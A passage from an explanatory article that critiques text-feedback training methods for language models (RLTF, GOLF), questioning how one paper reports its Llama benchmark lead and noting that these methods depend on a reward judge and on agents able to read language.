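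The result for Llama may be overstated. Nearly half of GOLF's lead comes from one of the six measures, a length-adjusted win rate, on which it scored 69.7. That is 61% higher than the score of the method with numerical rewards, but the paper gives the lead on the same benchmark as 12.7% when discussing its learning curves. If the smaller figure is right, GOLF's average lead over Critique-GRPO falls from 9 points to about 6. The gain for Qwen is smaller but doesn't depend on the 69.7 score.

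RLTF and GOLF avoid turning text into a reward formula, but both still need a reward score to tell whether a revision was better. The score comes from a program that checks the answer or from another language model. If it is wrong, a persuasive critique can lead the model to a worse answer, and training will reinforce that answer. People wrote none of the critiques in these experiments.

The methods also require an agent that can process language. A language model can use feedback such as "you forgot to check the second case" in its next attempt. The cooks in the kitchen are small networks whose input is a grid of nearby objects, so they can't use the sentence "Red should be the one to get the onion" until someone turns it into a reward or some other training signal.
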